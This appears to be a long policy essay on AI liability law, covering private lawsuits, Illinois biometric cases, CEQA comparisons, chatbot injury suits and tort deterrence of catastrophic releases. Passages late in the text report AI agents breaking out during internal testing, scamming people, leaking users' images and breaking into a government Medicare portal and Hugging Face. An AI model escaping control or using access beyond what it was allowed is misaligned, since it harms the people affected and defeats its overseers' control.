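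| CLAIM Act (U.S. House) | People harmed by a developer's AI agents | Damages, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft | Any size |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Injured natural persons | Compensation | Applies from December 2026 | Any size |
| New Jersey proposal | Private plaintiffs | $5,000 per violation | Proposed | Everyday |
| Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois) | People whose data a company mishandles, injured or not | $1,000 or $5,000; injunction | In force since 2008; amended 2024 | Everyday |

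The fullest case against suits without an injury is Goldberg and Hansen's *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, published in October 2025 by the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. Goldberg and Hansen accept that people hurt by AI should be able to sue, but argue that existing law already lets them. Both work at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies against these suits, so they know the subject well but are hardly neutral.

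They argue mainly that private lawyers have different incentives from prosecutors. A prosecutor can decide that a violation is trivial and ask the company to fix it. A private lawyer who earns a share of the damages does better by finding a small violation that affects a great many people. Companies then settle even cases they would probably win, because the possible award is so large. A 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $50 million, so it makes sense to pay $30 million to end even a very weak case.

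Goldberg and Hansen give several examples of private lawsuits under other laws. Federal law lets people collect up to $1,500 for an unwanted call or text, and plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before. One woman brought more than 600 suits in five years against hotels whose websites lacked information for disabled guests, though she didn't plan to stay at them. Before California voters passed Proposition 64, lawyers in the state sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate".

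Federal courts have tried to stop such cases. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't have standing to sue over a bare procedural violation that caused no concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it gave the example of a reckless driver who narrowly misses another car. The other driver was in danger but has no grounds to sue. By that reasoning, people exposed to a dangerous model that never hurts anyone can't collect damages in federal court. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, which is why Goldberg and Hansen worry most about state laws.

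The argument that attorneys general could enforce these laws instead is less convincing. Its evidence includes a 2021 report by California Attorney General Rob Bonta that 75 percent of companies that received a notice under the state's privacy law came into compliance. Bonta's staff could find many of those violations by reading a company's website, but they couldn't find a skipped safety test that way.

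### What happened in Illinois

The Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before collecting someone's biometric data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

Few people sued under the law at first. Then the Six Flags amusement park took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without consent, and his mother sued. Six Flags argued that the boy had suffered no injury. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that he didn't need one to sue, because losing control over one's biometric data is what the law was meant to prevent. Goldberg and Hansen report nine cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the next.

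*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) increased companies' potential liability much further. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had employees scan their fingerprints to use its computers. The court held, by four votes to three, that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 employees more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The majority replied that judges could award less, and invited the legislature to change the law.

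White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or a little under $1,000 per employee before legal fees. That was less than a tenth of one percent of the $17 billion, which was never a realistic measure of what the company would pay. The figure still gave the plaintiffs' lawyers leverage, because chief executives don't want to depend on a judge's leniency.

Other defendants paid much more. Facebook settled a case over its photo-tagging feature for $650 million, and about 1.6 million people who filed claims were due at least $345 each. Google paid $100 million over a similar feature. A jury found that the railroad BNSF had violated the law 45,600 times, which came to $228 million at $5,000 per violation. The judge ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

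Critics often cite a study by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found that the average payout was $506 for a plaintiff and $11.5 million for the lawyers. That comparison is unfair because it compares one person's share with the fee for representing the whole class. If lawyers took a third of a settlement, which is common, an $11.5 million fee would leave $23 million for the class, or $506 each for about 45,000 people. The fees may still be too high for cases that are often about a missing consent form.

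In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. Under that rule, White Castle could have owed at most $9.5 million for negligent violations and $47.5 million for reckless or intentional ones. The amendment eliminated the most absurd potential damages but kept the private right of action, and plaintiffs still don't have to prove an injury. This suggests that counting every scan caused at least as much of the trouble as letting uninjured people sue.

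The evidence that the Illinois law changed companies' behavior is mostly individual examples. In 2021, months after a judge approved its settlement, Facebook shut down its face recognition system and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason. The clearest success is against Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from the internet to build a face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the law, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide.

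The law also kept some fairly harmless products and features out of Illinois. Sony wouldn't sell its robot dog there because the dog recognized its owner's face, and Google turned off a similar feature on its home cameras. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, disabled some of its video filters in Illinois and Texas, though it denied that they used face recognition. No one has worked out whether the gain in privacy was worth the loss of these products and features.

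Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, which carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid as Facebook to settle a private suit in Illinois. So an attorney general can deter a large company at least as well as private lawyers can, if the penalties are large enough. But Texas didn't bring its first case under the 2009 law until 2022, a year after a judge approved the Illinois settlement. Companies could safely ignore the law for those 13 years, and Texas may well have learned from the private suits in Illinois that it was worth enforcing.

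### Small harms and class actions

Consumer advocates reply that without private suits, companies can keep the money they gain from violations that cost each victim very little. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system that wrongly cuts 200,000 claims by $60 each. The insurer gains $12 million. No customer will hire a lawyer over $60, and an expert to examine the system might charge $300,000. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, so the expert's fee comes to $1.50 per customer. An attorney general could also sue, but may never hear about the wrongly cut claims.

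AI can make class actions easier. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together for discrimination, because thousands of managers had made separate decisions about pay and promotion. If one program had made those decisions, the women's lawyers could have tested it once and used the result for everybody. But AI can also make class actions harder, because it lets companies treat each customer differently. If a chatbot misleads 200,000 people in different conversations, the company will argue that each conversation needs its own trial.

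Legislators can reduce this problem by making the developer liable, since its design choices affect every customer, or by penalizing the use of an unlawful system without requiring each person to prove what it did to them. Goldberg and Hansen would object that the second approach lets uninjured people sue. But sometimes people have been injured and nobody can identify them. Statistics might show that an employer's hiring program rejected 500 more Black applicants than it should have, without showing which 500. If the law strictly required each applicant to prove their own injury, the employer would escape liability entirely.

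Many companies' terms of service already send customers to private arbitration and forbid class actions. Courts have mostly enforced these terms since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). The AI LEAD Act would prohibit terms that waive a right or rule out a "forum or procedure" for claims under the act, which probably covers a ban on class actions. This might be the bill's most valuable provision for people with small claims. Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that endorsed the act, argues more generally that strong product liability makes companies consider safety while they design a product.

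Goldberg and Hansen also worry that a class settlement could end a seriously injured person's claim in return for a few dollars. That can happen, though in most class actions for money, people who read the notice can choose to leave the class and sue on their own.

Consumer advocates have the better argument about the insurer and the hiring program, but it doesn't carry over well to catastrophic risk. Someone badly injured in an AI-assisted attack has a claim large enough to interest a lawyer without a class action. If a developer skips a safety test and nothing happens, there isn't an obvious group to compensate, because a frontier safety rule protects everybody, whereas the Illinois law compensates the person whose fingerprint the company took. If a legislature awarded $1,000 to each user of a model with 100 million users, one missed test would cost the developer $100 billion. That would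 deter developers, but it would also give lawyers a reason to search every developer's framework for a broken promise, however trivial.

### How the question decides a bill's fate

Companies lobby hard against private suits, and legislators who want a law passed often drop the right to sue. In 2024, Vermont's legislature tried a compromise in a data privacy bill. The right to sue would have applied only to data brokers and companies handling the data of at least 100,000 residents, and it would have expired after two years. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill anyway, warning that the right to sue would make Vermont "more hostile than any other state to many businesses". The state senate failed to override the veto, so none of the bill became law.

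Colorado's legislature made the opposite choice the same year, letting only the attorney general enforce the first broad state law on AI. The law required companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect.

The law left out private plaintiffs, but who would pay the victims remained unsettled. In a special session in August 2025, the law's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, proposed replacing many of its duties with simpler disclosures. In return, the developer of an AI system and the business using it would share liability for the system's violations. Technology companies, businesses that use AI and consumer advocates negotiated a tentative deal, but it failed over liability. The legislature could agree only to delay the law from February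 to June 2026.

In May 2026, weeks before the new deadline, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. As before, only the attorney general can enforce it. Victims of discrimination can still sue under the state's older civil rights laws, and the new law divides responsibility between developer and user according to fault. A rejected job applicant can therefore sue over discrimination but not over an employer's failure to disclose that it used AI, even though the applicant may never learn of the discrimination without that disclosure.

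## Do lawsuits against AI developers work like CEQA lawsuits?

Lawsuits against AI developers have so far worked very differently from CEQA lawsuits. Plaintiffs usually sue after someone has been injured, they mainly want money, and the product stays on sale during the case. The two kinds of lawsuit would be much more alike if a law let anyone ask a judge to stop a release, or if damages grew so large that developers held models back to avoid them.

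### Who has made the comparison

Hardly anyone has argued in print that private lawsuits would do to AI what CEQA did to housing. *From Paralysis to Progress*, by Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, explicitly applies the abundance argument to AI. Frazier cites the years that NEPA reviews take and warns of "procedure-induced paralysis". He objects to the audits in the RAISE Act, the reporting duties in Colorado's law and a proposed AI agency in Vermont, but doesn't mention private lawsuits.

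Dean Ball makes the environmental comparison more directly in *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball argues that bills requiring companies to assess their software for bias repeat the mistake of environmental impact statements, because both presume that something new is harmful until its maker proves otherwise. Ball is the writer who comes closest to the CEQA objection, but calls these assessments perhaps the worst possible way to regulate AI, worse even than liability bills like SB 1047.

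*The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball 2025) warned that the Virginia and New Mexico versions of these bills would also let private people sue. Requiring a business to write an assessment and letting private people challenge it in court would be the closest equivalent to CEQA for software. Even then, the business would write the assessment itself, and there would be no government approval for a judge to cancel.

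The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues against AI lawsuits from a free-market position. It uses lawsuits over asbestos, tobacco, pesticides and small aircraft as warnings, but does not use environmental review in its argument.

Some people near the abundance movement want more of these suits. The Argument, a liberal magazine whose writers often favor building more housing, published Kelsey Piper's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*. Piper suspects that companies would "work quite hard" to stop their models from helping with crimes and scams if they were liable for the results. One reader objected to "regulation-by-casino", arguing that lawsuits are too unpredictable to produce good rules.

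The claim that AI lawsuits would work like CEQA lawsuits is therefore largely inferred from what the movement says about other kinds of lawsuits. It is still worth testing, because a legislature could write a private right of action that works like CEQA's.

### Timing, proof and remedy

Suppose a neighbor challenges an apartment building under CEQA, a group of users sues over a missing notice under a statute that awards them $1,000 each, and a family sues a chatbot company over a death.

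| | CEQA suit | Suit for statutory damages | Injury suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within 30 days of the approval, usually before construction | After the violation, with or without an injury | After the injury |
| Standing | Almost anyone who objected in time | Anyone the statute protects, though federal courts also require concrete harm | The injured person or the family |
| Proof | A flaw in the city's study | The violation | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the injury |
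| Remedy | The city must cancel the approval and redo the study | A fixed sum per violation, sometimes an injunction | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages or an injunction |
| Who pays for delay | The developer, even if the city wins | Mostly the plaintiffs | Mostly the plaintiff |

Delay strengthens the neighbor's bargaining position but weakens the family's, because the chatbot company keeps selling subscriptions during the lawsuit. A family that needs money may accept a smaller settlement to get paid sooner.

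The family also has much more to prove. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who doubts that courts will hold AI makers liable regardless of fault if judges regard AI as socially useful. The family would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring the product, and there is no settled standard for what careful companies do. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that a court doesn't always need to look inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge can infer that something was wrong with it, but a chatbot's part in a suicide is rarely that clear.

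### A right to stop and a right to be paid

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave the standard account of this difference in a 1972 Harvard Law Review article, which describes two ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, which courts enforce with injunctions, nobody may take or damage what someone owns without the owner's consent, so the owner can name any price. Under a liability rule, which courts enforce with damages, others may go ahead without consent if they pay what a court decides the loss was worth.

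New York's highest court had faced this choice two years earlier. Neighbors of a cement plant near Albany proved that its dust and vibration were harming their land, which would normally have entitled them to an injunction. But the company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there, while the neighbors' permanent losses came to $185,000. The court let the plant keep running if the company paid for those losses. With an injunction, the neighbors could have demanded any amount up to what closing the plant would have cost the company.

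Holdouts become a bigger problem as more people have the right to refuse. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned parcels into a park. Even if the town values the park at more than all the parcels together, each owner does best by refusing to sell until the others have sold, so the deal may never happen. If the town can take the land at a price set by a court, no single owner can block the plan.

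A CEQA suit works like a temporary property rule because lenders wait for the outcome before funding the project. Millions of Californians can bring such a suit, and a developer who pays one of them not to sue can still be sued by the others. An injury suit is a liability rule because the company can release its product without anyone's permission and pays if it hurts someone.

The legislature sets statutory damages in advance and may set them far above the harm. They look like a liability rule, but if they are high enough, they have the same effect as a ban. Goldberg and Hansen cite a 2020 case in which the marketing company ViSalus owed $925 million for unwanted phone calls, at $500 a call. An appeals court agreed that the company was liable but told the trial judge to consider whether the amount violated the Constitution.

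Gabriel Weil, replying to Frazier in a post for LawAI, gives another reason to prefer payment after harm. Anyone who approves or blocks releases in advance has to decide which risks are acceptable, and experts disagree enormously about the risks of AI. A court awarding damages doesn't have to settle that disagreement. Developers will pay a great deal if the pessimists are right and little if they're wrong. This works only for harms that a victim can trace to a company and that the company can pay for.

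An invented example shows how much the remedy matters. A model earns $500 million a month. An opponent's suit has a 5 percent chance of halting it for six months, and an injured user's suit has a 50 percent chance of winning $1 million. The expected costs to the developer are:

- suit to block: 0.05 × 6 × $500 million = $150 million
- injury suit: 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

The suit to block is a tenth as likely to succeed as the injured user's suit, but costs the developer 300 times as much. The opponent could reasonably ask for tens of millions of dollars to drop the case, even if they have lost nothing. The injured user can't expect a settlement much larger than the likely award plus what the developer would save on lawyers.

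The threat of a halt has an expected cost of *pTR*, where *p* is the chance of a halt, *T* is its length in months and *R* is the developer's monthly revenue. None of these depends on how much harm the plaintiff has suffered. An injury suit has an expected cost of *qD*, where *q* is the developer's chance of losing and *D* is the award, which is at least meant to measure that harm.

The example overstates the gap a little, because some customers would wait for the model to return and others would use the developer's older models in the meantime. But rivals release new models every few months, so a six-month halt could use up much of a model's commercial life. Damages can also grow, and a 10 percent chance of losing $1.5 billion has the same expected cost as the suit to block.

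### If anyone could enforce SB 1047's release ban

SB 1047 would have let only the attorney general enforce its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. If any Californian could have enforced the ban, an opponent could have sued on the day a developer announced a model and asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the model off the market until trial.

Such a suit would be harder to win than a CEQA suit. The neighbor only has to find a gap in the city's study, while the model's opponent would have to persuade a judge that its risk was unreasonable, against testimony from the developer's experts that its precautions were as good as anyone's. Filing the suit would also accomplish less by itself, because a developer with a finished model doesn't need a bank loan to release it and can put it online the same day. If the weights are free to download, an injunction a week later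 would be nearly useless.

The opponents could keep suing, though, because a ruling against one usually doesn't bind the others. If each suit has an independent 5 percent chance of halting the model, ten suits have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of producing at least one halt. Real suits wouldn't be independent, because judges read each other's rulings and California can send similar cases to a single judge. Even if the chance of a halt were only 20 percent, the developer in the invented example would face an expected loss of $600 million.

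A judge who can't tell whether a model is safe may well choose to delay its release. Holding back a safe model for a month costs money, but releasing a dangerous one might kill people.

The plaintiffs also wouldn't have to care about safety. Unions use CEQA to win labor agreements, and a rival developer would have an even stronger reason to delay a competitor's best model. Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, has already asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. The judge refused in March 2025.

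The abundance movement would be right to object to a law like this. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, keeping it off the market is much better than compensating victims afterward. That is a good reason to give somebody the power to stop a release, but a much weaker reason to give it to 40 million people. None of the frontier safety bills gives that many people this power.

### Could damages stop a release without an injunction?

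A lawsuit might lead a developer to withdraw a product even if no judge orders it. The R Street Institute predicts that lawyers will bring vague claims to keep developers in court until they settle or withdraw the product, and that the claims that survive will lead to years of expensive litigation over how AI systems work internally. R Street supports this mostly with general figures about American lawsuits, including the claim that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on them goes to lawyers and overhead. That seems too high, since even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns against such lawsuits, has put the share at about half.

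Small aircraft are better evidence. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making planes with piston engines in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, although no court had told it to stop. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna soon resumed production. Lawsuits can therefore drive a useful product off the market, though they don't explain the whole collapse, since expensive fuel, high interest rates and a glut of used planes also hurt sales.

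Ball thinks this could happen to AI. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball notes that Covid vaccines, commercial rocket launches and social media all had some legal protection from injury suits. Ordinary software has mostly avoided such suits without special protection, because its harms are rarely physical and its makers disclaim responsibility in their contracts.

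Another Hyperdimensional essay, from 2025, explains why a model's developer could end up paying for harm that other businesses helped cause. In its example, a startup builds a sales agent on someone else's model. A struggling company buys the agent and tells it to be more aggressive, and the agent defames a competitor. All three businesses contributed, but the competitor's lawyer will go after the developer because it has the most money. Investors who finance lawsuits for a share of the winnings can keep the case alive long after an ordinary plaintiff would have settled. The jury also sees the person who was hurt but not the people who benefited from the model.

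This argument is strong for misuse by customers, and Ball applies it only to that. In the same essay, Ball accepts that a developer should pay for its own misconduct. The example, which Ball presented as outlandish, was a model that escapes during internal testing and starts scamming people online. OpenAI's agents did something fairly similar in July 2026.

The invented model earns $6 billion a year. If each injury suit has an expected cost of $500,000, 12,000 suits a year would consume all of that revenue. If only a tenth of the revenue is profit, 1,200 suits a year would be enough to make the model not worth selling. Those numbers are possible because a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. But well over a thousand people a year would have to suffer injuries serious enough to give them an even chance of winning $1 million, and a product that did that much damage probably should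 come off the market.

Legal costs could lower the threshold. During discovery, before trial, each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. For a small claim, this can cost the developer more than the award would. Courts can limit the expense by grouping similar cases so that the developer produces its documents once.

Insurance may be a tighter constraint than either. Late in 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their business policies. A developer that earns billions can cover ordinary claims itself, but a startup can't, and hospitals and banks may not buy from an uninsured supplier. Injury suits are therefore more likely to keep small companies' products off the market than those of the largest developers, which train the riskiest models.

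The biggest payment by an AI developer so far had no visible effect on model releases. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books. Copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, and Anthropic told an appeals court that it might owe hundreds of billions of dollars. The Illinois biometric law produced the same kind of pressure to settle. In 2025 Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. It agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't withdraw any models and has released many since.

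### The record of injury suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot had said. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go forward. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes that the judge was cautious about giving chatbot output free-speech protection at such an early stage. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) also interprets the ruling to mean that a chatbot may count as a product, not merely a service or a form of expression.

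The Tech Justice Law Project's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and others over harm to minors. Settling spares the company a verdict and leaves other families with one trial judge's early ruling as their main precedent.

The company had already stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It did so in November 2025, without a court order. By then several other families had sued, federal regulators were asking questions and California had passed its companion chatbot law, so Garcia's suit was only one of the reasons. This restriction is the closest that injury suits have come to shutting down an AI product, though adults could keep using the chatbots.

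Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their 16-year-old son to kill himself. OpenAI's defense shows how hard causation can be to prove. The company replied that ChatGPT had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

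OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT. But OpenAI had released several newer models by then and said few people still chose GPT-4o. The suit may have sped up the removal, but it didn't delay the release of anything new.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* warns that companies afraid of lawsuits will have their chatbots recite a hotline number at the first sign of distress, or end the conversation. If talking to a chatbot helps some people through a bad night, that caution could do harm that courts won't consider. Nobody knows how that harm compares with the benefits of the added caution.

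In February 2026, the order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated the Raines' case with similar suits from around California. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in all, with claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. One judge can settle the legal questions the cases share, whereas the port of Oakland had to fight its opponents one after another.

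Coordination of these lawsuits does not extend across state lines. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen new complaints from two days in October. Eight came from attorneys general, who filed separately even though they share the same lawyers and used long identical passages. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. Four of the five private suits will probably join the California group. One of them concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (December 1, 2026) described Habib's father and other relatives as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

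Some suits concern violence against other people. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A woman has also sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it couldn't have known about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone. The victims in these cases never agreed to OpenAI's terms of service, so a contract can't settle who pays.

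None of the cases had gone to trial when The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* surveyed them in 2026. But the article noted that juries in California and New Mexico had recently found technology companies liable for harms such as social media addiction. A few such verdicts against AI companies would raise the cost of settling every pending case.

Only one of these cases has led a judge to block anything, and that order covered a single customer's account. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her and would use it again now that he was out of a mental health facility. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued. The judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.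 Her lawyer said the ruling took less than one business day. Courts can act before an injury when a particular person is in danger, but such a narrow order barely burdens the developer.

The suits over agent hacking are more like CEQA lawsuits. The four nonprofits that sued five developers in November over the summer's breakouts want an injunction before anyone has suffered a catastrophe. If they win, a judge could tell the companies how to test their models. Unlike CEQA, the law they are using doesn't let people sue merely because they are worried.

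Other victims would have more ordinary claims. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents also leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. The ChatGPT users could sue for damages for invasion of privacy.

During two years of injury suits, developers have added parental controls, barred minors from one product and paid settlements, but no court has delayed or blocked the release of a new model.

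### Where people do sue to block

Some AI-related lawsuits do seek to block something, usually a building or a law. Like other buildings, a data center needs local approval, a large loan and a particular piece of land, so its opponents have the same leverage as the neighbor in the apartment example. Prince William County in Virginia rezoned more than 2,000 acres next to the Manassas battlefield for a data center complex called the Digital Gateway. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county hadn't advertised its hearing properly, a reason unrelated to whether the site was suitable for data centers.

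Lawsuits over power plants can also slow AI, because data centers need electricity. Artificial Weights' *The False Choice Between Creating Abundance and Constraining Autocracy* describes how a coalition of Kennedys and Kochs held up offshore wind farms for more than a decade with lawsuits over trivial procedural violations. The abundance objection applies directly to these cases. For someone who wants AI to develop quickly, zoning lawsuits are a bigger threat than personal injury lawsuits.

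Copyright is the one area where a private plaintiff might get a model destroyed. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, asking for damages and the destruction of models trained on its articles. No court has ordered that destruction, and OpenAI has kept releasing models during the case. But copyright owners are protected by something like Calabresi and Melamed's property rule, and a credible threat to destroy a model would be worth far more in a settlement than a newspaper's lost sales.

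AI developers also sue to block the laws that regulate them. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado's law on AI discrimination, about two months before it was due to take effect. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge barred the state from investigating or penalizing anyone under the law while the case went on, according to *Law and Technology*, an online tracker. The legislature was already trying to rewrite the law, so the suit probably affected the timing of the May replacement more than its content. Still, xAI obtained its order within weeks, and nobody has obtained a similar order against a frontier model.

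xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, has also asked the courts to block a California law that makes developers disclose what data they train on. It argues that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment, and the case has reached the federal appeals court for the western states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling could undo other transparency laws already in force. SB 53 would be exposed, since it depends on making developers publish their safety frameworks.

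## Can tort liability deter a catastrophic release?

The AI injury suits filed so far each concern one victim or one family. Frontier safety laws aim to prevent disasters that kill dozens or thousands of people, and tort law can help only if the fear of a lawsuit influences a developer before the first disaster. That would require victims to be able to win in court and the developer to be able to pay them.

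Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether its safeguards work, and a criminal uses the model to write malware that cuts off electricity in three states for a week. Patients die when hospital generators run out of fuel, the sudden loss of power ruins factory machinery, and thousands of restaurants lose a week's business.

### Where the victims' claims could fail

The patients' families would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the deaths. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* concludes that AI developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care, and that those who skip rigorous safety procedures face considerable liability (Ramakrishnan et al., 2024; key findings reprinted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability*, 2024).

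Judges often decide whether a company was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, skipping a precaution is careless if *B* < *pL*, where *B* is the precaution's cost, *L* is the loss and *p* is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of that loss. If a $10 million test of the safeguards would have cut the chance of a $20 billion blackout by a tenth of a percentage point, it would have prevented $20 million in expected harm, so the developer should have run it.

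Juries seldom have numbers like these, so they rely heavily on what other companies do. If most developers run the test, skipping it is strong evidence of negligence, according to RAND. A cautious developer can therefore raise the standard for its competitors by publicizing its methods. But if nobody runs the test, the families have to persuade a jury that the whole industry is careless. Hand reached that conclusion in 1932 about tugboats without working radios, but such rulings are rare.

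*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that courts also tend to ask narrow questions. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done less damage. Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, and to ignore whether it should have built such a model at all. For a catastrophic release, the decision to build the model may matter more.

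The restaurants would probably recover nothing, because negligence law protects people against physical injury and property damage but imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this gap a "remedial black hole". If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, nobody may be liable, although a human salesman who did the same would be. Ramakrishnan wants judges to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Without a change like this, most victims of an attack that shut down the payment system would probably recover nothing either.

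If the families sued, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the blackout. Most American courts would reject that defense if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts require more than foreseeability, and some have protected gun makers even from liability for crimes that were easy to predict. The defense is weaker for a developer whose published safety framework lists cyberattacks as a risk, because it can't easily call one unforeseeable.

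The families must also show that the criminal needed the model. If a rival's model could have produced the same malware, the developer will argue that the blackout would have happened anyway. Sometimes victims won't know whom to blame. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of someone who never learns that a criminal used an AI system to steal their bank password.

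If an AI agent attacked the grid on its own, California's AB 316 would bar the developer from defending itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously, as Yao explains in *Acting with AI* (2026). Plaintiffs would still have to show what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behavior alone if the model had clearly malfunctioned.

Product liability could help with that, but it has gaps of its own. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that most claims would concern a model's design, and that since 1998 the leading guide for judges has called for weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is much like negligence. Product liability also generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it wouldn't cover a model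 that escaped during internal testing, a stolen model, or many of the models that developers give away. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so product liability wouldn't cover that attack.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would help victims most. People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to both. When deciding whether an activity qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Only a few companies train frontier models, which helps the victims' case. But judges rarely recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object.

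Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although developers earn only part of the benefit. Suppose a model that finds software flaws saves its users $10 billion, of which the developer earns $1 billion, and criminals use it to do $2 billion in damage. Society is $8 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for the damage would lose $1 billion, so it would withhold the model. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers a negligence rule, with changes to fix its flaws.

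A legislature could avoid much of this problem by limiting strict liability to harm that an AI system does unprompted. Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, would hold a developer liable when its system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

### Shavell's four tests

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between liability after harm and safety rules before it. One is whether companies or officials know more about the risk. If companies do, it makes sense to let them choose their own precautions and pay for any harm that results. AI developers know more about their models than any regulator. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Weil says the key advantage of liability is that the government doesn't have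 to know which steps would make a model safe.

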